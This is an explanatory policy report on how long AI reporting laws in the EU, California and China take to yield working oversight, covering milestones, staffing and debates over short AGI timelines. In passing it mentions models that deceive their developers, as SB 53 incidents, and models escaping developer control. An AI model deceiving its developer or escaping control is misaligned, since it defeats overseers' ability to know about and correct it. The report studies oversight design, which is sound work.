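# From AI reporting law to working oversight: how long it takes in the EU, California and China

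## What must exist before a reporting law yields usable information

An AI reporting law obliges companies that develop AI models, or offer services built on them, to send information to a public authority. The information may describe what a model can do, how the company has assessed its dangers, or an accident. China introduced such a duty in 2022, the European Union's began to apply in 2025 and California's in 2026. Such duties remain uncommon elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries as of August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 of the 105 entries on serious incident reporting record that no rule exists.

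Before a reporting law can yield usable information, officials have to write procedures, hire people who understand the subject and open a channel for the reports, and developers have to write the reports. A law's lead time is the time from its enactment to a stated later milestone. The milestone must always be named because the same law can have a lead time of months until developers must comply and years until anyone can fine them.

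### Why governments want reports

The company that builds an advanced AI model holds most of the evidence about its risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but leave much of this unpublished. Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows of it.

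Voluntary disclosure has not closed the information gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored major developers on openness. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models in use. The report says governments in particular need such information to check the AI they buy, design policy, and decide where to spend limited enforcement resources. How soon they need it depends on the use. An agency responding to a model that has escaped its developer's control cannot wait months for a report, as a legislature drafting next year's bill can.

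### The three regimes

The EU AI Act places its reporting duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the EU term for models that can do many tasks. The heaviest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Providers of these models must also report serious incidents and supply technical documentation on request. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office.

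California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call the reporting threshold high because an incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES an internal-use risk summary, a confidential account of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

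In China, a provider files documents about an algorithm or AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, in a procedure called bei'an (filing). The main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text from AGORA), require this only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the requirement covers every AI service open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). Models that a company keeps in-house fall outside the rules. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings for generative AI, one with the central CAC and one with its provincial office.

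| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of GPAI models, chiefly those posing systemic risk | Frontier developers; large ones have an extra duty | Providers of AI services open to the public |
| What | Notice of a systemic-risk model; serious incidents; documentation on request | Critical safety incidents; internal-use risk summaries (large developers) | Algorithm and product details; a security self-assessment; for large models also test sets and blocked keywords |
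| To whom | AI Office | Cal OES | CAC, central and provincial |
| When | Notice within two weeks; incidents "without undue delay" | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Before launch; changes within ten working days |

### What makes a report usable

A usable report reaches staff able to assess it, with enough detail and early enough to inform a decision. A developer can comply with the law without providing such a report. California's incident form, for instance, must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official can learn from those answers that something went wrong, but needs much more information to work out why. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists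 logs of what users and AI agents did, changes to the system's permissions, and records of who approved which safeguards.

SB 53 leaves developers even more discretion over the internal-use risk summary, since it requires only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that such documents cover what the internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safety measures apply to them and who governs them. The statute does not require developers to follow that outline.

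Timeliness is hard to judge from the deadlines alone. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and discovery can be slow. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. For GPAI models, the AI Act requires reporting "without undue delay", as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and sets no number of days. The Act's fixed deadlines of two to 15 days are in a separate article on high-risk AI systems, but fixed deadlines in the same range bind GPAI providers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

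A reporting law also needs functioning oversight, meaning that the authority receives usable reports, reviews them and can act on them. Bommasani and colleagues similarly call for a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and basing decisions on them. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit, but does not require it to review internal-use risk summaries.

### The milestones

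Ten milestones mark the way from a law to functioning oversight, usually in something like this order.

1. Enactment. The measure becomes law: by the governor's signature in California, by entry into force in the EU, by promulgation in China. Every lead time starts here.
2. Implementing rules. An executive body settles binding procedures that the law left open. In the EU the Commission does this through an implementing act. California needed little of it. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make rules on key definitions before the bill passed.
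3. Guidance. The authority explains how it reads the duties, without binding force. It may also issue templates, as the CAC does for each category of algorithm.
4. Staff. The authority hires or reassigns people who can assess a report. This milestone has no obvious finishing line. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported 145 people at the AI Office in July 2026, 38 of them in its safety team, and a Commission request for 38 more.
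5. Intake channel. The authority opens a portal, secure mailbox or filing system. The one on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts critical safety incidents and internal-use risk summaries, and members of the public can use it too.
6. Application date. Developers must comply from this day, which the law itself normally fixes.
7. First report. A developer writes one and sends it. For periodic reports the calendar determines when; for incidents, the first report waits for an incident.
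8. Enforcement date. From this day the authority may compel information and impose penalties. The two powers can lie with different bodies: in California only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.
9. First review. Staff read a report, check it and put questions to the developer. Checking is the difficult part, and Pi and colleagues doubt that Chinese authorities can fully verify the detailed technical material they receive.
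10. First decision that used a report. The authority might demand a safety measure, refuse a filing or alert another agency. Outsiders can seldom date this milestone, because the reports behind it are mostly confidential.

China departs from the sequence by requiring a provider to file before launch. The CAC therefore reviews a service before the public can use it, whereas an incident report in California or the EU describes something that has already happened.

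### Why the longest chain sets the total

Some steps run in parallel, so adding up the time each step takes overstates the delay. Other steps depend on earlier ones. Engineers cannot finish a portal until they know what information it must collect, and reviewers cannot assess reports until companies send them. The lead time to a milestone is therefore the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps leading to it, which project planners call the critical path.

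A hypothetical law applies 12 months after enactment and becomes enforceable 24 months after enactment. Developers must submit their first periodic report three months after the reporting duty applies and the guidance and intake channel are both ready.

| Step | Months it takes | What it waits for | Month it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing rules | 8 | Enactment | 8 |
| Guidance | 4 | Rules | 12 |
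| Staff | 12 | Enactment | 12 |
| Intake channel | 6 | Rules | 14 |
| First report | 3 | Guidance, channel, application date | 17 |
| First review | 2 | Report, staff | 19 |
| First decision | 3 | Review | 22 |

The durations add up to 38 months, but some steps overlap, so the lead time to the first decision is 22 months. Five consecutive steps determine that lead time: the rules, the intake channel, the report, the review and the decision (8 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 3). Hiring is the longest single step, but it runs alongside these, so halving it to six months would not bring the decision forward. Halving the work on the channel would save two months instead of three, because the first report would then have to wait for the guidance, which is ready in month 12. Hiring would delay the decision if it took longer than 17 months. If it took 20, the first report would go unread from month 17 to month 20,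 and the decision would slip to month 25.

Extra money or effort may speed up work on a portal, but only an amendment can change the application and enforcement dates written into the law.

### What "in force" can mean

The invented law also shows why it is unhelpful to say only that a reporting law is in force. Between months 12 and 14, the law binds developers, but the authority has no channel for receiving their reports. Between months 14 and 24, the authority can receive reports but cannot compel them. If a developer declined to answer a reviewer's question in month 18, the authority would have to wait six months before it could require an answer.

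Existing laws allow a reporting duty to begin before the regulator has a way to receive reports or the power to compel them. SB 53 instructs Cal OES to establish its reporting mechanisms but sets no separate deadline for opening them, so the statute does not guarantee that a portal will exist when the duty begins. The EU deliberately delayed enforcement. The AI Act's commencement clause, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, starts the duties on GPAI providers on 2 August 2025 but delays the article on fining them. The European Commission confirms that its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In the intervening year, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It could learn a good deal from companies willing to talk but could not force the others to provide information.

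An authority with full legal powers may still lack the information it needs to establish that those powers apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts, such as how much computing power went into an unreleased model, to show that the law covers the developer, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. The first report therefore depends on a developer coming forward, even after enforcement begins.

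How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI advances. People with "short timelines" think AI that can do most cognitive work, or automate AI research, is likely within about one to five years. The invented law would take 22 months to reach a first decision, which is longer than the shortest of those timelines and more than a third of the longest.

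## Three views on whether reporting mandates can be ready in time

A government that expects its reporting law to take 22 months to inform a decision could look for something faster than legislation. It could also enact the reporting duty at once, ahead of any heavier regulation, so that the 22 months begin sooner. Or it could accept the wait, reasoning that officials and companies need the time to do the work properly. Each option has serious advocates, though few support it without qualification.

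### Ordinary lawmaking is too slow

Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a measure that has to work within six to twelve months needs an urgency clause (which takes a two-thirds vote), a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. He calls passing new bills in time for short timelines "much harder, although not impossible". If legislators passed a bill in the ordinary way in 2027, it would take effect in January 2028, more than thirteen months after Moses was writing on 17 November 2026.

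Jurkovic (2026) had set out the window of six to twelve months four days earlier, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any cognitive task.) Jurkovic expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027, and his median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. He argues that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to make its systems safe during that acceleration, only a pause or much slower development within six to twelve months would avert catastrophe. He therefore recommends pressing the companies to slow down "without government involvement" and pressing California for a law or an executive order. He would turn to Washington if an AI incident occurred roughly ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts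 AI models. He thinks most people doing non-technical work in AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to produce results so soon.

Set out as an argument, the position has four premises:

1. AI capable of causing a catastrophe may well arrive within one to two years.
2. Only measures that take effect within about a year can prevent that catastrophe.
3. A bill that legislators have yet to pass will not take effect in time by the ordinary route.
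4. Executive orders, emergency powers, voluntary agreements or the companies' own decisions can take effect in time.

If all four hold, advocates should put their effort into the faster routes.

The third premise is the best supported, at least for California, but it counts only against new reporting laws and amendments to fix existing ones, not against duties that are already law. Most of those thirteen months would be spent drafting and passing the bill. Once the governor has signed, the wait until January is short, about three months for SB 53.

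The fourth premise is weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026) gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend measures on mandatory audits, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. An executive order is quick, but as Moses describes it, this one directs agencies rather than developers, and recommendations do not bind anyone. The route also depends heavily on one officeholder. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. Moses ends by hoping for a new shutdown law once the next governor takes office, and although an urgency clause would make that law faster, it would still require legislation.

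These views build on an older argument about law and technology, the "pacing problem", which holds that a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the main statements of this argument. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that technology is speeding up, as the exponential growth of computing power and DNA sequencing illustrates, while legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts are slowing down. As one example, he notes that the US Congress tied the requirements for meeting the national ozone standard to the standard then in force and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

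A reporting law can become outdated in much the same way if its coverage depends on how much computing power companies use, as it does in the EU and California. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to provide for changing such thresholds over time and, if necessary, replacing the measure itself.

Marchant still saw a role for legislatures in 2011. His suggested remedies included expedited rule-making, mandatory periodic reviews, sunset clauses (expiry dates that force a legislature to revisit a law) and rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argued more strongly for "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly. Because of the pacing problem, he wrote, "it isn't reasonable nor responsible to wait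 for the legislative wheels to turn". He recalled discussions of nanotechnology 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted on binding law alone. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

Marchant's own data are a reason for caution about the soft-law alternative. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and tested each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Programmes did better when they had legitimacy and some indirect sanction. Stem cell research has such a sanction, because the leading journals publish only researchers who show that they follow the agreed standards. Marchant expects more difficulty where a guideline would hurt companies' profits, and a pause in developing the most advanced models would be among the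 most costly for them.

The third and fourth premises are also in some tension. Marchant thinks voluntary standards for self-driving cars have a chance because manufacturers want to avoid formal regulation. If AI companies believe that legislation cannot arrive in time, they have less of that motive, and voluntary agreements become weaker. Companies' voluntary restraint may therefore depend on a legislature that they believe could act, even if slowly.

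### Reporting should come early

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how California should carry out SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislators who suspect they do not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly, they write, that "responding prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies", but delay could leave society vulnerable to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies gain the means to verify companies' claims, and legislators use what everyone has learned to write the next round of policy.

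The approach goes back to Bommasani and colleagues, who in June 2025 recommended several forms of "evidence-generating policy", rules that give later policymakers more evidence. They took no position on any particular bill, but they argued specifically for reporting harms that occur after a model's release. Even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so a government has to find out what goes wrong in practice. Some of the reported risks may fall within the powers of existing regulators, who could then act without a new AI law, while others would reveal gaps in those powers.

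The argument for early reporting runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers hold facts about AI risks that governments need and do not have.
2. Governments know too little to write detailed safety rules now, but cannot safely wait until they know more.
3. A duty to report is a light burden, and does little damage if it turns out to be badly aimed.
4. The facts will arrive soon enough, and officials will understand them well enough, to improve later decisions.

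The third premise distinguishes reporting from other regulation. If legislators prescribe the wrong safeguard, companies spend money building it and may neglect a better one, whereas asking for the wrong report leaves an official with an unhelpful document.

Even so, a reporting law faces a smaller version of the same dilemma. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Those decisions include which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in safety frameworks and how to sort incoming incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the history of the internet, where early choices about design and governance had lasting effects. A poor incident form could also last, and the hurry to start collecting evidence makes one more likely.

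People with short timelines can accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth. Suppose incident reports from 2026 persuade California's legislators to pass a safety standard in 2027. On the usual legislative schedule, the standard would take effect in January 2028, close to Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence. Evidence for later rules is worth little to someone who doubts those rules would arrive in time.

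The best reply is that a report need not lead to a new law. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an existing regulator can act on it. A governor can also rely on it when issuing an order. These faster routes arguably depend on good information even more than legislation does, because an official who invokes emergency powers has little time to show that there is an emergency. Jurkovic counts independent assessments that investigate incidents and loss of control among the most promising technical work for people outside the companies. He wants much the same facts as the supporters of SB 53 but would get them through these assessments.

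Moses has a different complaint, which is that companies write their own risk reports. He says these reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, and he gives high priority to making developers accept more outside evaluators. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues largely share his concern about trusting companies without verifying what they report. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but arrangements for outside verification are coming later. Under another Californian law, SB 813, the state will accredit independent auditors for developers who volunteer for an audit, and the criteria for choosing those auditors are not due until 1 May 2027.

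Early reporting might also build the agency that later regulation will need. In his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland argues that lawmakers will master a technology more easily if they follow it from the beginning than if they start shortly before its introduction. They can also influence its design before other systems depend on it and it becomes hard to change. By the same reasoning, officials who have spent two years reading incident reports should be better at running a more demanding scheme, if they stay. The agency is competing for staff with the companies it oversees. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

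### Rules need time to take hold

The European Commission made the administrative case for waiting in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Those duties include risk management, testing and documentation. They are separate from the reporting duties on GPAI providers, which the proposal left on their original schedule. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would supervise compliance. The Commission argued that starting the duties anyway would raise costs for businesses and public authorities. It proposed to start them once standards and other support were available, with fixed final dates in case the preparations overran.

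California's own audit legislation allows a long lead time. AB 1405, as Moses summarises it, creates a mandatory register of people who audit AI systems, sets standards for their independence, and starts in 2029. Newsom's September order also told agencies to speed up the audit laws, so he evidently thought the state could move faster than its legislation required.

Marchant, writing for the Carnegie Council, gives another argument for patience, although he is better known for criticizing law as slow. He says binding law often comes before people have agreed on a problem or understood it. On this view, a phase-in period gives legislators a chance to discover their mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

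In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a broader reason to expect that there is time. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit the pace of its effects on society more than capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor developed the underlying theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They found that in safety-critical fields the use of AI trails invention by decades, largely because of safety concerns.

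Three premises together give the case for phasing in a law:

1. Companies cannot comply well, and authorities cannot supervise them, until standards, guidance and staff exist.
2. Duties that begin before then raise costs without a matching gain in safety.
3. AI's effects on society arrive slowly enough that the delay does little harm.

The Commission argued for the first two, and Kapoor and colleagues argued for something close to the third. The combined argument goes further than either, because the Commission was discussing high-risk systems and Kapoor and colleagues were discussing society's adaptation to AI in general. It takes an extra step to draw any conclusion about when a reporting duty should start. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report that made the case for incident reporting, so he evidently sees no conflict between early reporting and slow social change.

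The first premise applies only partly to reports. A company needs no technical standard to tell an official in plain language that one of its models has caused an injury. But analysts need agreed categories and a template to compare that account with other companies' accounts. The case for phase-in is therefore stronger for the detailed content of reports than for the basic duty to send them, and a legislature could start the duty early and add the detailed requirements later.

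The third premise depends on how a harm spreads. Job losses and medical errors grow as organisations adopt AI, so slow adoption gives a regulator time. Harm from a model that escapes its developer's control inside the company does not depend on adoption. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and they want to measure progress towards it to get early warning. Their first tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. These findings are evidence against the shortest timelines, but the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve, and the results could change.

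Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reform of existing procedures and criticise people who treat institutions as fixed. In the drug example, they treat the discovery that trials are the bottleneck as a starting point and ask how testing could become faster. Someone who took the same approach to a reporting law would ask how much of its phase-in period is needed for necessary work and how much exists only because the statute set that date.

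### Where the views part

One person could, without contradiction, want incident reports now, a slower start for technical standards and an executive order for emergencies. The disagreement is mostly about facts and depends on four questions.

The California calendar shows how long a new bill takes, and the Commission's trouble with standards shows that preparation can run past a legal deadline. Neither shows how long it takes to get from enactment to a report that a competent official has read. If that takes a few months, the objection to ordinary lawmaking applies only to the time legislatures take to pass bills, and governments that already have a law can disregard the objection.

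The case for early reporting depends more than the other two views on whether the reports are usable. Its supporters can accept thin reports for a while, as long as the reports improve and officials learn from them. If companies keep sending reports that satisfy the law but give the authority little useful information, then the critics who want outside evaluators are right about the remedy, and the Commission's argument for settling standards first becomes somewhat stronger, even for reporting.

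Marchant proposed remedies in 2011 on the assumption that better procedures would let legislatures and agencies move faster. Defenders of phase-in periods reply that much of the delay is spent on necessary work. Both could be right about different steps, but shortening a step reduces the total delay only if that step is on the critical path.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that their estimates were not hugely different and that either one calls for a serious plan. If a reporting system first informed a decision at the end of 2028, the chance that it would come too late for such an event would be around 20% by Erdil's estimate and above 50% by Kokotajlo's.

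## The EU AI Act: two years from law to enforcement powers

The EU has the longest planned gap between enactment and enforcement of the three regimes, at two years, from 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2026. Making the law had already taken three years. The Commission proposed it in 2021 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), and legislators added the chapter on GPAI models during the negotiations.

### The timetable for GPAI models

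| Step | Date | Time from entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Commission decision setting up the AI Office | 24 January 2024 | 6 months before |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | – |
| Rules for the scientific panel | 7 March 2025 | 7 months |
| Legal deadline for the Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 | 9 months |
| Publication of the Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 11 months |
| Commission guidelines on GPAI models | 18 July 2025 | 11½ months |
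| Application date | 2 August 2025 | 12 months |
| Adoption of the implementing act on procedure | 20 July 2026 | 23½ months |
| Enforcement date | 2 August 2026 | 24 months |
| Implementing act in force | 10 August 2026 | 24 months and 9 days |
| First formal information requests | 24 August 2026 | Almost 25 months |
| Duties apply to models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 36 months |

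The Commission began building the AI Office to enforce the AI Act before the Act became law. Because the office is part of the Commission's digital department, the Commission could create it by its own decision, without a separate statute.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, took longer to set up. The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025. Its press release of 30 July 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes the first meeting of the panel's 60 experts as recent but gives no date, so well over a year seems to have passed between the rules and the meeting. An alert from the panel is one of the grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model, but the Office could not order an evaluation before August 2026, so the panel's late start probably did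 not delay any evaluations.

The implementing act, which sets out how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine, came closer to causing trouble. Officials were still drafting it on 2 December 2025, sixteen months after the AI Act entered into force, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*. The public could comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The Commission adopted the implementing act on 20 July, 13 days before the enforcement date. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so for eight days the Commission had enforcement powers but the detailed procedures for using them did not yet apply. The Commission sent its first formal requests two weeks later, and the gap had no visible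 effect.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm briefing WSGR Data Advisor. This exception probably matters less for safety than its length suggests, because the leading companies replace their most capable models within months. Providers can still argue about which models qualify, and WSGR Data Advisor advises them to determine whether the duties already apply to each model and to document their reasoning.

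### The Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify what an adequate assessment contains. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, supplies the detail. Article 56 of the Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. Eight days later, the Commission published guidelines explaining which models and companies the duties cover.

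The application date did not move, so the delay left providers less time to prepare. They had seen earlier drafts but had only about three weeks to compare the final text with their own practices and decide whether to sign.

Most large developers signed. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused the Code altogether. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while providers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and must answer them in greater detail.

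The Commission also points providers to the Code in place of technical standards for GPAI models, which do not exist. As of October 2026 it had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write any, according to the European Parliament. The Code has less legal force, because only a formal standard gives companies that follow it a presumption of compliance with the Act. But it was much faster to produce, which probably mattered more to an authority trying to start work on a fixed date.

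### A year of duties without powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* is the official account of the year between the application date and the enforcement date. In the technical compliance dialogues, AI Office staff and companies discussed how to improve the companies' risk assessments and safeguards. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code, so the two sides had an agreed text to discuss.

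The AI Office calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026. The official account omits how many notifications arrived, how many dialogues took place and what any company changed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how many usable reports the year produced. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach in this period very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, so this is the view from the companies' side.

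The evidence is better on what the AI Office could not get. In spring 2026, EU officials wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised concern over its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that OpenAI was offering access to one of its models, but that talks with Anthropic had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access, KFGO reported. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier also said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if it needed it, once the AI Office's powers began in August. Until then, the Commission's access depended on what each company chose to offer.

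Compliance with the duty to publish a summary of training data was easier to check, since the Commission supplies a template and anyone can see whether a company has filled it in. After a year of binding duties and friendly dialogue, many developers had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and some had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Compliance with the safety duties may have been better, because companies have commercial and legal reasons to be guarded about training data that do not apply to incident reports.

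Some incident reporting began before the enforcement powers took effect. At the end of July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about recent incidents before making them public, Euronext reported.

### What providers must send, and what the Commission must ask for

The missing powers mattered because the Act makes the most detailed information available only on request.

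| Information | Which providers | How the Commission gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Those with systemic-risk models | Unprompted, within two weeks |
| Serious incident reports | Those with systemic-risk models | Unprompted, "without undue delay" |
| Safety framework and reports on each model | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter | Unprompted, under the Code |
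| Summary of training content | All | The provider publishes it |
| Technical documentation | All | On request |
| Access to the model, including source code | Any whose model the Commission evaluates | By Commission decision, since August 2026 |

A provider that had not signed the Code of Practice had to report only its model's existence and any serious incidents without being asked. To learn how such a company tested its model, the AI Office had to ask, and until August 2026 the company risked no fine if it declined to answer. Signatories agreed to send their safety documents without waiting for a request. During the year before the AI Office gained enforcement powers, its knowledge of a company's safety practices therefore depended heavily on whether the company had chosen to sign.

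Even the documents that signatories send are self-reports. In an open letter, three civil-society organisations and several researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, for example about computing power and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The AI Office must keep companies' submissions confidential. The Act's general article on confidentiality has applied since 2 August 2025, so it protected material that companies submitted during the first year. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the implementing act on procedure. Companies must send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect in the EU as a handwritten one. A document counts as received on the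 day the Commission acknowledges it. If the file does not open, contains malware or has a signature that the Commission cannot verify, it does not count as received, and the sender can correct the fault. Companies can use registered mail or hand delivery only in exceptional cases.

In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If officials decide to disclose material that the company claims is secret, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, which takes effect no sooner than a week later. A company that faces a possible fine can have the unredacted file examined only by named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts.

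The rules on model evaluations protect the Commission as well. It can ask for the same level of access as the provider's own employees, including the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). It may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which could otherwise show the provider what the Commission was looking for.

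The opening date of the intake channel for GPAI providers is less clear. The Act set no deadline for one, and the Commission's account of the first year does not mention how the information arrived. By 30 July 2026 the AI Office had also opened a complaint tool, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These give the AI Office sources other than the developers. For models that a company uses in-house, employees may be the only such source.

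### Staff

Of the AI Office's 145 staff in July 2026, 34 worked in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. Other counts from the same weeks are close. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a combined 71 for the two teams, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36. Roughly half of the AI Office therefore works in the two teams closest to supervising GPAI models, and not all of those people assess companies' reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

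The 38 further posts that the Commission requested are not yet approved. Soares reports that the allocation depends on the EU's 2027 budget procedure. Politis reports that the Commission has advertised contract positions and expects about 40 places to open in the two teams during 2027. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the 38 posts as an expansion that the EU had already made by the end of July. Soares's account is more likely because it is more specific and fits the 2027 hiring dates. On that timetable, the additional staff will start between five and seventeen months after the enforcement date.

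According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030. That figure covers only GPAI supervision, so it should be compared with the 72 people in the two teams rather than the AI Office's total of 145. If all 38 new posts went to the two teams, they would have 110 people, about two-thirds of the recommended minimum. But some of the new staff may do other work. The Commission justified the posts by "new enforcement tasks", and in 2026 legislators also made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems built on the models it already supervised.

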